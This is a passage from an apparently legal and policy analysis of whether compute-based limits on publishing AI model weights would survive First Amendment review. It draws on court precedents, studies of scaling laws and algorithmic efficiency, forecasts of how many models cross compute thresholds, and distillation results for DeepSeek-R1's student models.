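The challengers in the Texas case pointed out that the one-third threshold did not cover many places where children find pornography, including social media. The Supreme Court answered that Texas could reasonably think that sites with a higher proportion of sexual content are less suitable for children than sites with a lower proportion. It cited no study for that view and did not ask why Texas had chosen a third rather than a quarter.

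A rule based on a proportion can produce odd results. A site with 100 videos must check ages if 34 of them are pornographic, but a site with a million videos is exempt if 300,000 of them are, even though a child could find far more pornography there. Under the Court's reasoning, such cases do not invalidate the rule, because courts applying intermediate scrutiny judge the rule as a whole.

The Court took its standard from *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), a case about a city's guideline on amplified sound. A rule is close enough to its purpose if the government's interest "would be achieved less effectively" without it and it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Almost any proxy with some connection to the danger meets the first requirement, since even a threshold that caught one hazardous model in ten would make the public slightly safer than no threshold. The second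 requirement is harder to meet. Under a test from *Ward* that the Court also used in the Texas case, a rule is likely to fail if a substantial portion of its burden on speech does nothing to advance its goals.

In the cable case, the judges had figures for that burden. Must-carry had put local stations on 5,880 channels that would not otherwise have carried them, about 1.2% of the roughly 500,000 U.S. cable channels. Of 11,628 cable systems, 94.5% had not dropped any programs as a result, and the rest had dropped an average of 1.22 services each. The cable companies argued that national averages did not show the crowding on urban systems, and that the rules still caused thousands of individual infringements of speech.

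In the opinion on FindLaw, the majority answered by comparing the burden with the benefit. The cable companies conceded that most of the 5,880 stations would have lost their places without the rules, so the number of channels the companies lost was about the same as the number of broadcasts the rules saved. Local stations occupied another 30,006 channels, but cable companies had carried those voluntarily before 1992, and the majority did not count them as a significant burden.

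This is the closest the Court came in these cases to measuring fit in numbers. The comparison would count against a poorly aimed limit on model weights, because keeping a developer from publishing a harmless model does nothing for safety, whereas every station that a cable company had to carry against its will served the law's purpose.

The Texas ruling also supports a ban less than its relaxed treatment of the one-third line suggests. The majority reasoned that children have no right to see the material, that states have long required age checks in shops, and that the burden on adults is modest and incidental. A footnote adds that for fully protected speech, a ban and a lesser burden receive the same level of scrutiny. The government could not get the same lenient review simply by calling a licensing scheme a burden instead of a ban.

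Even in this case, the majority called intermediate scrutiny "deferential but not toothless". Texas had conceded that it could not demand an affidavit from a visitor's biological parent as proof of age. That requirement would serve the same purpose as an identity card but keep out many adults for no good reason.

The TikTok law also contained a numerical threshold. Besides naming TikTok, Congress created a general procedure for apps controlled by a foreign adversary. The procedure covers companies whose app has more than one million monthly active users, and it exempts apps mainly for reviews of products, businesses or travel. The Supreme Court did not rule on the million-user threshold or the exemption, because the government had not used the general procedure against TikTok. The decision therefore contains no holding on thresholds that a lawyer could cite to defend a compute threshold.

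The procedure is still a useful model for drafting because, like SB 1047, it uses the number only as a first step. The president must also determine, after public notice, that the particular app presents a significant threat to national security.

### Gaps and exemptions

Challengers in both 2025 cases argued that the laws left comparable dangers unregulated. Both times, the Court replied by quoting *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), under which the First Amendment contains "no freestanding underinclusiveness limitation" and a government need not address every part of a problem "in one fell swoop". A compute threshold that missed some small hazardous models would not fail for that reason alone.

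A law's gaps can still count against it as evidence of the state's motive. This was one of the problems in *Brown*, where the state gave no persuasive reason for treating video games worse than other media. The Court wrote that this raised "serious doubts" about whether the state was pursuing the interest it claimed.

Courts can be similarly suspicious of money thresholds. In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected a tax on the press with a dollar exemption that left only a few newspapers paying. The cable companies later relied on that decision because must-carry singled them out too. The Court distinguished the earlier case on two grounds. Cable companies had a special characteristic, physical control over most of the programs that reached a subscriber's home, which was the source of the danger to broadcasters. Must-carry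 also applied to nearly all cable systems, exempting only the smallest.

In the TikTok case, the special characteristic was a foreign adversary's ability to use the app to collect data on an enormous scale. In each case the government won because the feature that set the company apart also made it dangerous. If a release ban applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and covered five companies, the challengers would cite *Minneapolis Star*, since revenue has no such connection to danger.

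### Alternatives that the government did not choose

The Texas litigation allows a fairly direct comparison of the two tests because two courts applied them to the same law and the same one-third line. The district court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the age checks. It accepted that protecting children was a compelling interest but thought Texas could have encouraged parents to install filtering software, which would burden adults less. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and found the filters irrelevant, even if they worked at least as well as age checks.

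An earlier federal law on the same subject had failed in court because filters were available as an alternative. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, age verification did not appear to be the least restrictive way of protecting children online when the Court considered that law.

The justices disagree about how often a law can survive strict scrutiny. The majority in the Texas case described it as almost always fatal. Justice Kagan, dissenting, would have applied it and thought the law might well survive, since Texas might have had no less restrictive way to reach its goal. The TikTok litigation gives her view some support, because the appeals court there assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law.

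Alternatives can also matter under the milder test. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court held that a state had burdened substantially more speech than necessary because it had not considered less restrictive measures that other places had used successfully. This differs from the Texas case because the state had ignored a proven alternative. If one state showed that capability tests reliably identified the dangerous models, another state that banned releases based on FLOP alone, without considering those tests, would be open to challenge under *McCullen*.

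A government can most easily avoid that problem by studying the alternatives and keeping the results. Cable companies had suggested that viewers could use a switch to alternate between cable and an antenna, which would have made must-carry unnecessary. Congress had a 1991 study conducted after the government had promoted these switches for several years. It found that only 11.7% of cable-connected televisions had both a switch and an antenna, and only 38% of households with a switch had ever used it. The cable companies also proposed a narrower version of must-carry, but it would have protected just 14% of the stations that the 1992 rules added. Their proposal to subsidize weak stations lacked details, and the majority found it hard to judge whether it would work.

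In the TikTok case, officials spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a security agreement with ByteDance before concluding that the agreement would not remove the risk. Justice Gorsuch, who doubted whether the law was content-neutral, gave weight to that effort. He also considered the other options one by one, reasoning, for example, that warning users would not protect the people in their contact lists and that criminal penalties in the United States would not deter agents in China.

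### Rules on publishing computer code

None of these cases involved material that people publish and computers then run. Two appeals courts have considered such material under intermediate scrutiny.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged the same export controls on encryption that Daniel Bernstein had fought. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. The judges accepted that national security can justify limits on speech, but they required proof of real harm, as the first *Turner* case had. They found that the record did not settle whether security concerns should prevail, and sent the case back for further proceedings.

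The government's side won in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, a magazine publisher, had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and a federal statute prohibited distributing such tools. The Second Circuit treated the program as speech but held that the statute targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Corley also suggested no narrower way to prevent the instant, worldwide distribution of a tool that anyone could run.

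The statute in *Corley* hardly needed a proxy, because it covered tools for getting around copy protection and Corley's program was one. A capability trigger resembles this statute more than a compute threshold does, because it also depends on what the software can do. But the resemblance holds only as far as the test measures that accurately, and experts may disagree about whether a model could really help someone make a weapon. There was no such doubt that Corley's program unlocked DVDs.

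The encryption controls included a numerical proxy, the length of the secret key that scrambles a message. For much of the 1990s, a company could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys fairly easily but faced much tighter controls on longer keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so key length was closely related to what worried the government. Training compute is less exactly related to how hazardous a model is. The courts in *Bernstein* and *Junger* did not decide whether the government had set the limit at the right number of bits.

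### Permits and vague standards

Bernstein won in the Ninth Circuit because the panel objected to the licensing system. Officials could refuse a license on broad grounds of national security and foreign policy, they had no firm deadline for deciding some applications, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The panel did not decide how dangerous encryption was or whether the controls covered the right programs, so its ruling had little to do with fit.

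The panel was applying a line of cases that began with *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A cinema operator had shown a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, and the Supreme Court struck down the censorship system because it lacked procedural protections. Most of the safeguards that Mark and Scher list for AI licensing, such as prompt decisions and court review, come from *Freedman*.

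*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) concerned an Ohio city that let its mayor decide which newspapers could put vending boxes on public property. The mayor had to give a reason for refusing a permit, but could say only that it was not in the public interest. The Court ruled for the Plain Dealer, a newspaper that had not applied for a permit. With so few standards to constrain the decision, the mayor could punish a critical newspaper and no judge would be able to tell. Publishers might also soften their criticism to keep their boxes.

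A compute threshold has no such weakness, because an official cannot lower a developer's FLOP count as a favor. A law against releasing "dangerous" models would be much more open to abuse, because an official could refuse a license to a company that had annoyed the government and cite a safety concern that outsiders could not check.

Vagueness and poor fit are separate faults in a rule, and fixing one can make the other worse. "Models that would help a novice cause mass deaths" describes the hazard almost perfectly, but two honest officials could disagree about whether a given model qualifies. A fixed test of 200 virology questions with an 80% pass mark would remove that disagreement. It would also turn the capability trigger into another proxy, since a model could pass or fail for reasons unrelated to how much it would help a real attacker.

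Clear standards are not enough to justify every kind of restriction. To justify what Mark and Scher call a classic prior restraint, such as classifying AI research, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. If a judge treated a flat ban on publishing weights as the same kind of restraint, the predictions that satisfied the Court in the cable and TikTok cases would probably not be enough.

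### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The first major First Amendment test of an AI transparency law is still in progress. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted material. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued as the law took effect in January 2026. On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued.

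A law that forces a company to publish something usually faces strict scrutiny unless it concerns commercial speech (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*). Judge Bernal thought AB 2013 probably concerned commercial speech, because the summaries it requires help the public decide whether to use xAI's model or a competitor's (ruling quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

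Bernal suggested that the summaries might qualify for the lenient test for factual, uncontroversial disclosures, but he doubted that this test applied outside cases of misleading advertising. He chose a form of intermediate scrutiny, a test of whether the law requires more than necessary, and then decided it was too early to answer that question. He wrote that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. California's win so far therefore provides almost no guidance on how closely a disclosure law has to fit its purpose.

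xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief in July. The Knight Institute, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), says it argued that the public needs more information about these systems and that transparency laws can break the companies' hold over it. The judges heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

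xAI claimed that California's real aim was to root out certain kinds of bias in training data, which would have made the law look like an attempt to influence what models say. It cited an analysis prepared for the state senate, but Bernal found that the remarks about bias came from a supporter's testimony and that nothing in the statute required developers to report on bias. The state would have had a harder case if legislators had put those remarks in the statute. A government defending a rule as a weapons measure could likewise weaken its case by including other complaints about AI in the findings.

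The Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions, several of which Sokhansanj and Arnold describe, suggest that California is safer asking for facts than for opinions. In 2019 the court allowed a city to make shops warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal guidelines on radiation. It later blocked a California law that made online businesses report on the risks their products posed to children, because the law required them "to opine on" harmful content. Courts have also rejected mandatory cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

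In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit split California's climate disclosure rules in a broadly similar way. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the state may require companies to disclose greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

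California would probably find it easier to defend a duty to report a model's training compute than a duty to publish the developer's assessment of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Training compute is close to a plain fact, while experts differ on that assessment because it is a matter of judgment.

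## Statistical studies of training compute and capability

A developer can measure its training compute, but a government that restricts publishing model weights above a compute threshold must also show that compute is related to danger. Most of the evidence comes from statistical studies of how models improve with more compute and how quickly later developers achieve the same results with less.

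### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers measure its prediction errors with a number called the loss, and a lower loss is better. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a formula that a team at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. Formulas like this are called scaling laws.

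Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure. A developer with more compute can train a larger model, use more text, or both, which lowers the model's loss.

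Returns to training compute diminish. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a series of small models, and their results imply that ten times more compute removes only about 19% of the avoidable loss. Loss also falls smoothly as compute increases, with no jump at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, so a legislature cannot derive a compute threshold from a scaling law.

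Models with lower loss are usually better at tasks such as writing code or answering exam questions, and some of the capabilities that improve are dangerous. Loss predicts capability less reliably than compute predicts loss, and capability predicts hazard less reliably still.

### Compute as a first filter, and Hooker's objections

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for risk, but they still think it is the best available way to choose which models regulators should examine and test.

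Their main reason for using compute as a filter is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so 10^26 operations would take about 530,000 of them a week. Large runs also cost a lot, so the filter mostly spares small companies. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, made a similar case in 2024 for compute as an initial filter that developers can apply before training.

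Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere at the time, gives several examples of small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, for instance, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many weights.

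That comparison overstates the problem for a compute threshold. Meta trained its small model on far more text, so the gap in compute is much narrower. The Llama model used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon used 3.8 × 10^24, about five times as much. Still, the model trained with less compute performed better, and it came out only seven months later. Heim and Koessler reply that better methods weaken a threshold gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust it. Whether they are right depends on how quickly the threshold weakens.

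Hooker also argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether 10^26 is the right threshold. No government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26. Heim and Koessler concede the uncertainty but argue that the threshold should only start an inquiry. That defense does not help a government that uses the threshold to forbid publication.

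Another complaint is that vague rules on what counts as training compute invite developers to exploit them. Heim and Koessler think the details matter little when the largest runs grow about fourfold a year. They would count only pre-training, the main run on a large body of text, because later fine-tuning usually adds about 1%. This advice is now outdated because developers put much more compute into post-training, the stage in which they teach a pre-trained model to reason and follow instructions. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 analysis explaining that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Under a ban, the details would also matter a great deal to a developer whose training compute was just below the threshold.

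Hooker also noted in 2024 that no released model had reached 10^26 operations, so the American threshold was based on a belief about future models. Hooker wanted governments to say which future risks they had in mind. Released models have since reached the threshold, but the request is still a good one, and a court would probably ask for the same explanation.

The two sides disagree less about policy. Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to each year's models and an index that combines several measures of risk. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the threshold and combine it with capability tests. They would keep compute as the first step because the tests are harder to run and need a finished model. The need for a finished model is less of a drawback for a rule on publishing weights, since such a rule applies to finished models.

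### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

The speed of erosion is a question about algorithmic efficiency. Researchers have two main ways of estimating it from existing models.

Researchers have two ways to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. The first is to pick a level of capability, such as a benchmark score, and find the models that reached it with less and less compute. A line through those models shows the rate of decline. The second is to take a large set of results and fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and time.

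Ho and colleagues fitted an equation. They collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on how well they predicted passages from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They then added progress to the scaling law by assuming that a model with a given N and D performs as if both numbers grew by a constant percentage each year. From the data they estimated T_N, the time in which better methods halve the number of weights needed for a given loss, and T_D, the equivalent for training text. The halving time for compute, T_C, follows from

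1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If the number of weights and the amount of text developers needed each halved every 16 months, the compute they needed would halve every 8 months.

The median estimate was that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. People usually quote the halving time as "about eight months", which means that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year.

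Ho and colleagues cautioned that they measured only pre-training, and that developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Their trend implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, but they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000 times in the data. They also found no compelling evidence that a developer could use modern methods to make an extremely small model perform like a much larger one.

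### Newer estimates, and why they disagree

Some later estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, cites a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3x a year based on the falling price of using open models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5x a year. It measures capability by the length of the tasks that models can complete, which is more practical than measuring how well they predict Wikipedia text, but one of its key inputs comes from only two families of models.

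Other estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on a common scale. Its direct comparisons give a median of about 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 400, but its authors call this method "quite unreliable". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a different index of capability. Its weighted average is 60 times a year, and its median is 16.

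Anson Ho, a joint first author of the 2024 study, reviewed this literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's best guess for the rate is now 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. The review also reports that the 2024 study's interval, recalculated with updated data, is 1.5 to 64 times a year, far wider than the original.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The studies of Wikipedia text leave out post-training. The benchmark studies include some of it, but their results can reflect practice on a particular test rather than general ability. Distillation, in which a model is trained on a stronger model's outputs, also looks like a large gain in efficiency if researchers ignore the compute used to train the stronger model.

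Small samples make these estimates less reliable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* required only three models for each line in its direct comparisons. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain in efficiency every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year, which is implausible. Statistical models rely on assumptions to avoid such results, but the assumptions can also be wrong. One of Ho's papers assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that they do not, and argued that the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower.

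The deepest disagreement is over whether a single rate exists. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments instead of collecting published results. They replaced the modern components of a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with older ones, one at a time. Most components changed the training compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together, including the move from an older type of network called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9.

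They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss that both could reach easily, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to the size of large models in 2023 implies a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training text, which both matter more at larger scale, account for 88% of that gain, measured logarithmically.

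Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates such algorithms with a hypothetical method that cuts compute needs by a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000 at 10^25. A developer with a small budget would hardly notice it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for an extreme version. In the usual model, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute, so doubling A doubles everyone's capability. In the extreme version, capability is min(A, T) × T. Raising A from 10 to 100 then leaves a developer with T = 5 at a capability of 25, but raises the capability of a developer with T = 100 from 1,000 to 10,000.

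If the best methods only work at large scale, a compute threshold would cover hazardous models for longer than the headline rates suggest. But the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights, about one fourteen-thousandth of Llama 3.1-405B, and Ho calls the extrapolation heroic. Ho suspects that better training data explains much of the progress, partly because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

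*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises another possibility, that researchers found methods suited to large scale because they were working at large scale. A ban on publishing models above 10^26 would give open-weight developers a reason to look for methods that work below that threshold.

### What the rates would do to a threshold

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, and the requirement halves every eight months. It falls to 5 × 10^25 after eight months, 2.5 × 10^25 after sixteen and 1.25 × 10^25 after two years. The same calculation with other published rates gives very different answers:

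| Rate of progress | Halving time | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times a year | 11.2 months | 2.3 × 10^25 | 3.1 years |
| 2.8 times a year | 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| 10 times a year | 3.6 months | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 60 times a year | 2 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The slowest rate comes from Gundlach and colleagues, the eight-month rate from Ho and colleagues, the next from Epoch AI and the fastest from MIRI. After two years, the highest and lowest estimates of the requirement differ by a factor of about 800. Even within the original interval for the eight-month estimate, the requirement ranges from 2.5 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^25.

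The 10^26 threshold, which the three state laws still use, dates from October 2023, a little over three years ago. A capability that needed 10^26 FLOP then would need about 10^25 now at the slowest of these rates, 4 × 10^24 if the required compute halves every eight months, and 8 × 10^22 if it falls tenfold each year. Gundlach and colleagues would object to using their figure this way, because they think the gains depend on scale. But if their figure is even roughly right, a threshold that matched a particular danger in 2023 is now about ten times too high to cover it.

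The uncertainty could help a government under intermediate scrutiny. In the cable case, the Supreme Court let Congress choose between reasonable readings of disputed evidence. A legislature could likewise choose one of these estimates, but it would have to explain why. A legislature that never updates its threshold is in effect assuming that methods do not improve, which none of these studies supports.

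### How many models a fixed threshold covers

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. In an April forecast, Kumar and Manning (2025) gave median estimates of 77 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and 24 with more than 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026. By the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold and 45 to 148 above the higher one, with 90% confidence.

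A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. The two central forecasts for the end of 2026 are close, but both extrapolate trends up to early 2025, so both could be wrong for the same reason. Epoch AI counts a model and its later post-trained versions as one, so a law that treated each version as a new model would cover more.

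Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) and another 22 that it cannot rule out, but the list ends with releases from mid-2025. Of the 33, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any training run it knows of. Luca Bertuzzi, who covers AI policy for the news service MLex, reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The European Commission had not committed to changing the threshold.

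Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is above a compute threshold, because developers now publish fewer details. Epoch AI labels its estimates of training compute by reliability. A "confident" estimate may be wrong by a factor of three, and a "speculative" one by a factor of thirty. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a central value of 1.5 × 10^26 operations and a likely range that starts at half the American threshold. Anthropic presumably knows the true number, but a challenger trying to count the models that a law wrongly covers would not.

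These counts are good evidence that the burden is growing, but weaker evidence that overinclusion is growing. Methods improve, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 should be more capable than one trained with 10^26 in 2024. The share of covered models that are hazardous could therefore rise along with the total. In the earlier example of 100 models, a compute threshold that covers 40 models instead of 20 fits better than before if 30 of the 40 are hazardous.

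To show overinclusion, a challenger must identify harmless models above the threshold, and Epoch AI's list includes some candidates at 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo generate video and would be of little use to someone building a biological weapon. Newer open-weight models have long surpassed Inflection-2, a chatbot model from 2023, so publishing its weights today would add very little to what a criminal can already download. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP excludes these models, but the number of outdated models above it will grow too.

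### Why the threshold would have to move in two directions

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better training methods. More developers can afford to train a model with any given capability (the access effect), and every developer gets more from its budget (the performance effect). The developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and the others reach them later.

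A legislature that wants to stop the spread of a known danger, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, has to lower its compute threshold as the access effect lets smaller developers build models with that ability. If it wants to catch new dangers where they first appear, it has to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

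A threshold of 10^26 operations could serve today both to identify models that pose a fixed level of danger and to track the largest training runs. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, the threshold for a fixed danger should fall to 1.25 × 10^25 in two years. If the largest runs grow 25-fold over the same period, the threshold that tracks them should rise to 2.5 × 10^27, which is 200 times higher.

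A threshold that falls along with the compute needed for a given capability would soon cover many models. Halving every eight months would bring it from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP in under seven years, and a tenfold drop each year would do so in three. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. *The Closing Window* (2026) extends the trend to the point where someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip and limits based on compute would stop working.

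A rising threshold keeps the regulatory burden steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would capture only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Hooker's percentile would have a similar effect. But a rising threshold would also lift restrictions on a model's weights because another company had trained a larger model, even if the older one could still help someone make a weapon.

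A model's danger can also change for reasons unrelated to compute. Heim and Koessler point out that regulators might learn that models just above the threshold pose little risk, or that society might get better at resisting attacks. Either would be a reason to raise the threshold. For example, if software companies used AI to fix most of their old security flaws, a model that finds such flaws would be less dangerous to release.

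Courts judge fit against a law's stated purpose, so the legislature has to decide which purpose the law serves. A law would be easy to attack if its findings mentioned both the spread of known weapons and the unknown risks of the largest models, but it set a single fixed compute threshold. The challenger could show that the threshold is too high for one purpose and too low for the other.

### From correlation to hazard

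Training compute predicts relative capability best when models differ widely in compute. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP will almost certainly outperform one trained with 10^22 FLOP. A dispute over a threshold would involve models with much smaller differences in compute, where it predicts capability less reliably.

Epoch AI sometimes has to estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, so it tested the method on models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with most errors between factors of 1.1 and 5. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25. A rule with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not have covered it, even though it performed like a model above the threshold. Epoch AI limited the comparison to models that used compute efficiently, and a broader mix would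 probably show larger errors.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some observers blamed this on weaker methods.

More importantly for a court, these studies measured how well models predict text, answer test questions or complete tasks, not how hazardous they are. General ability probably helps with dangerous work, so a strong model deserves more suspicion than a weak one. But if a developer trained two models with the same compute and removed papers on dangerous viruses from the training data of one, their general scores might be almost identical, even though only the other could help someone work with such a virus. A compute threshold would treat the two models alike, and so would any study that relied on their general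 scores.

A correlation also describes only the average, while narrow tailoring depends on how many hazardous models fall below the threshold and how many harmless ones fall above it. A scaling law doesn't provide those counts, so it couldn't be used to fill in the table for the 100 invented models. A government could better estimate them by sampling models from both sides of its proposed threshold, removing their safeguards and giving them all the same tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. The results would also show whether a different threshold would have caught more hazardous models without wrongly restricting more harmless ones.

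## Comparisons of distilled and low-compute models with earlier frontier models

Comparisons of individual models can identify cases that a compute threshold would miss. If a model trained with little compute matches a hazardous model trained with far more, a threshold set between the two amounts is underinclusive.

### How distillation works

In distillation, the stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. The simplest form has four steps:

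1. The developer collects questions, preferably ones whose answers a program can check.
2. The teacher generates a worked solution to each question.
3. The developer discards solutions that are wrong or hard to read.
4. The developer trains the student to predict the remaining solutions token by token, just as it once learned to predict ordinary text.

Anyone who can query a teacher model can train a student model on the text it produces. A developer that controls the teacher can also train the student on the teacher's logits, the numbers used to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

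A distilled model's abilities depend on the compute used to train its teacher, to run the teacher on the questions, and to train the distilled model, or student. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* (2025), written with Google DeepMind staff, points out that policies typically count only the student's training. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

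### DeepSeek-R1's students

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It also published six distilled models built from existing open-weight models by Alibaba and Meta. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the company assembled about 800,000 samples, three quarters of them worked solutions from an intermediate version of R1, and trained each distilled model on the whole set two or three times.

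The samples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion. For the student with 32 billion weights, the 6 × N × D formula gives at most 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the distillation. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the model DeepSeek started from, so distillation added less than 0.1% to that compute.

DeepSeek compared the students with two leading American models of 2024 on contest mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). The scores are percentages:

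| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | No estimate | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 for its first version (speculative) | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion weights | No estimate | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1 student, 14 billion weights | 1.6 × 10^24 | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
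| R1 student, 32 billion weights | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The two larger students far outperformed Claude at mathematics and programming but not at science. The training samples probably explain much of this difference, since about 600,000 covered mathematics and code and only about 10,000 covered science. The smallest student beat GPT-4o at contest mathematics but did much worse on everything else in the table. These results are therefore better evidence that a compute threshold would miss models that program well than that it would miss models with expert knowledge of biology, which DeepSeek did not try to distill.

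DeepSeek also trained another copy of the same base model, Alibaba's 32-billion-weight model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers to problems it attempts. After more than 10,000 steps, this copy scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, well below the distilled copy, so a ranking by FLOP count would put the weaker copy first. Guo and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning on small models takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation.

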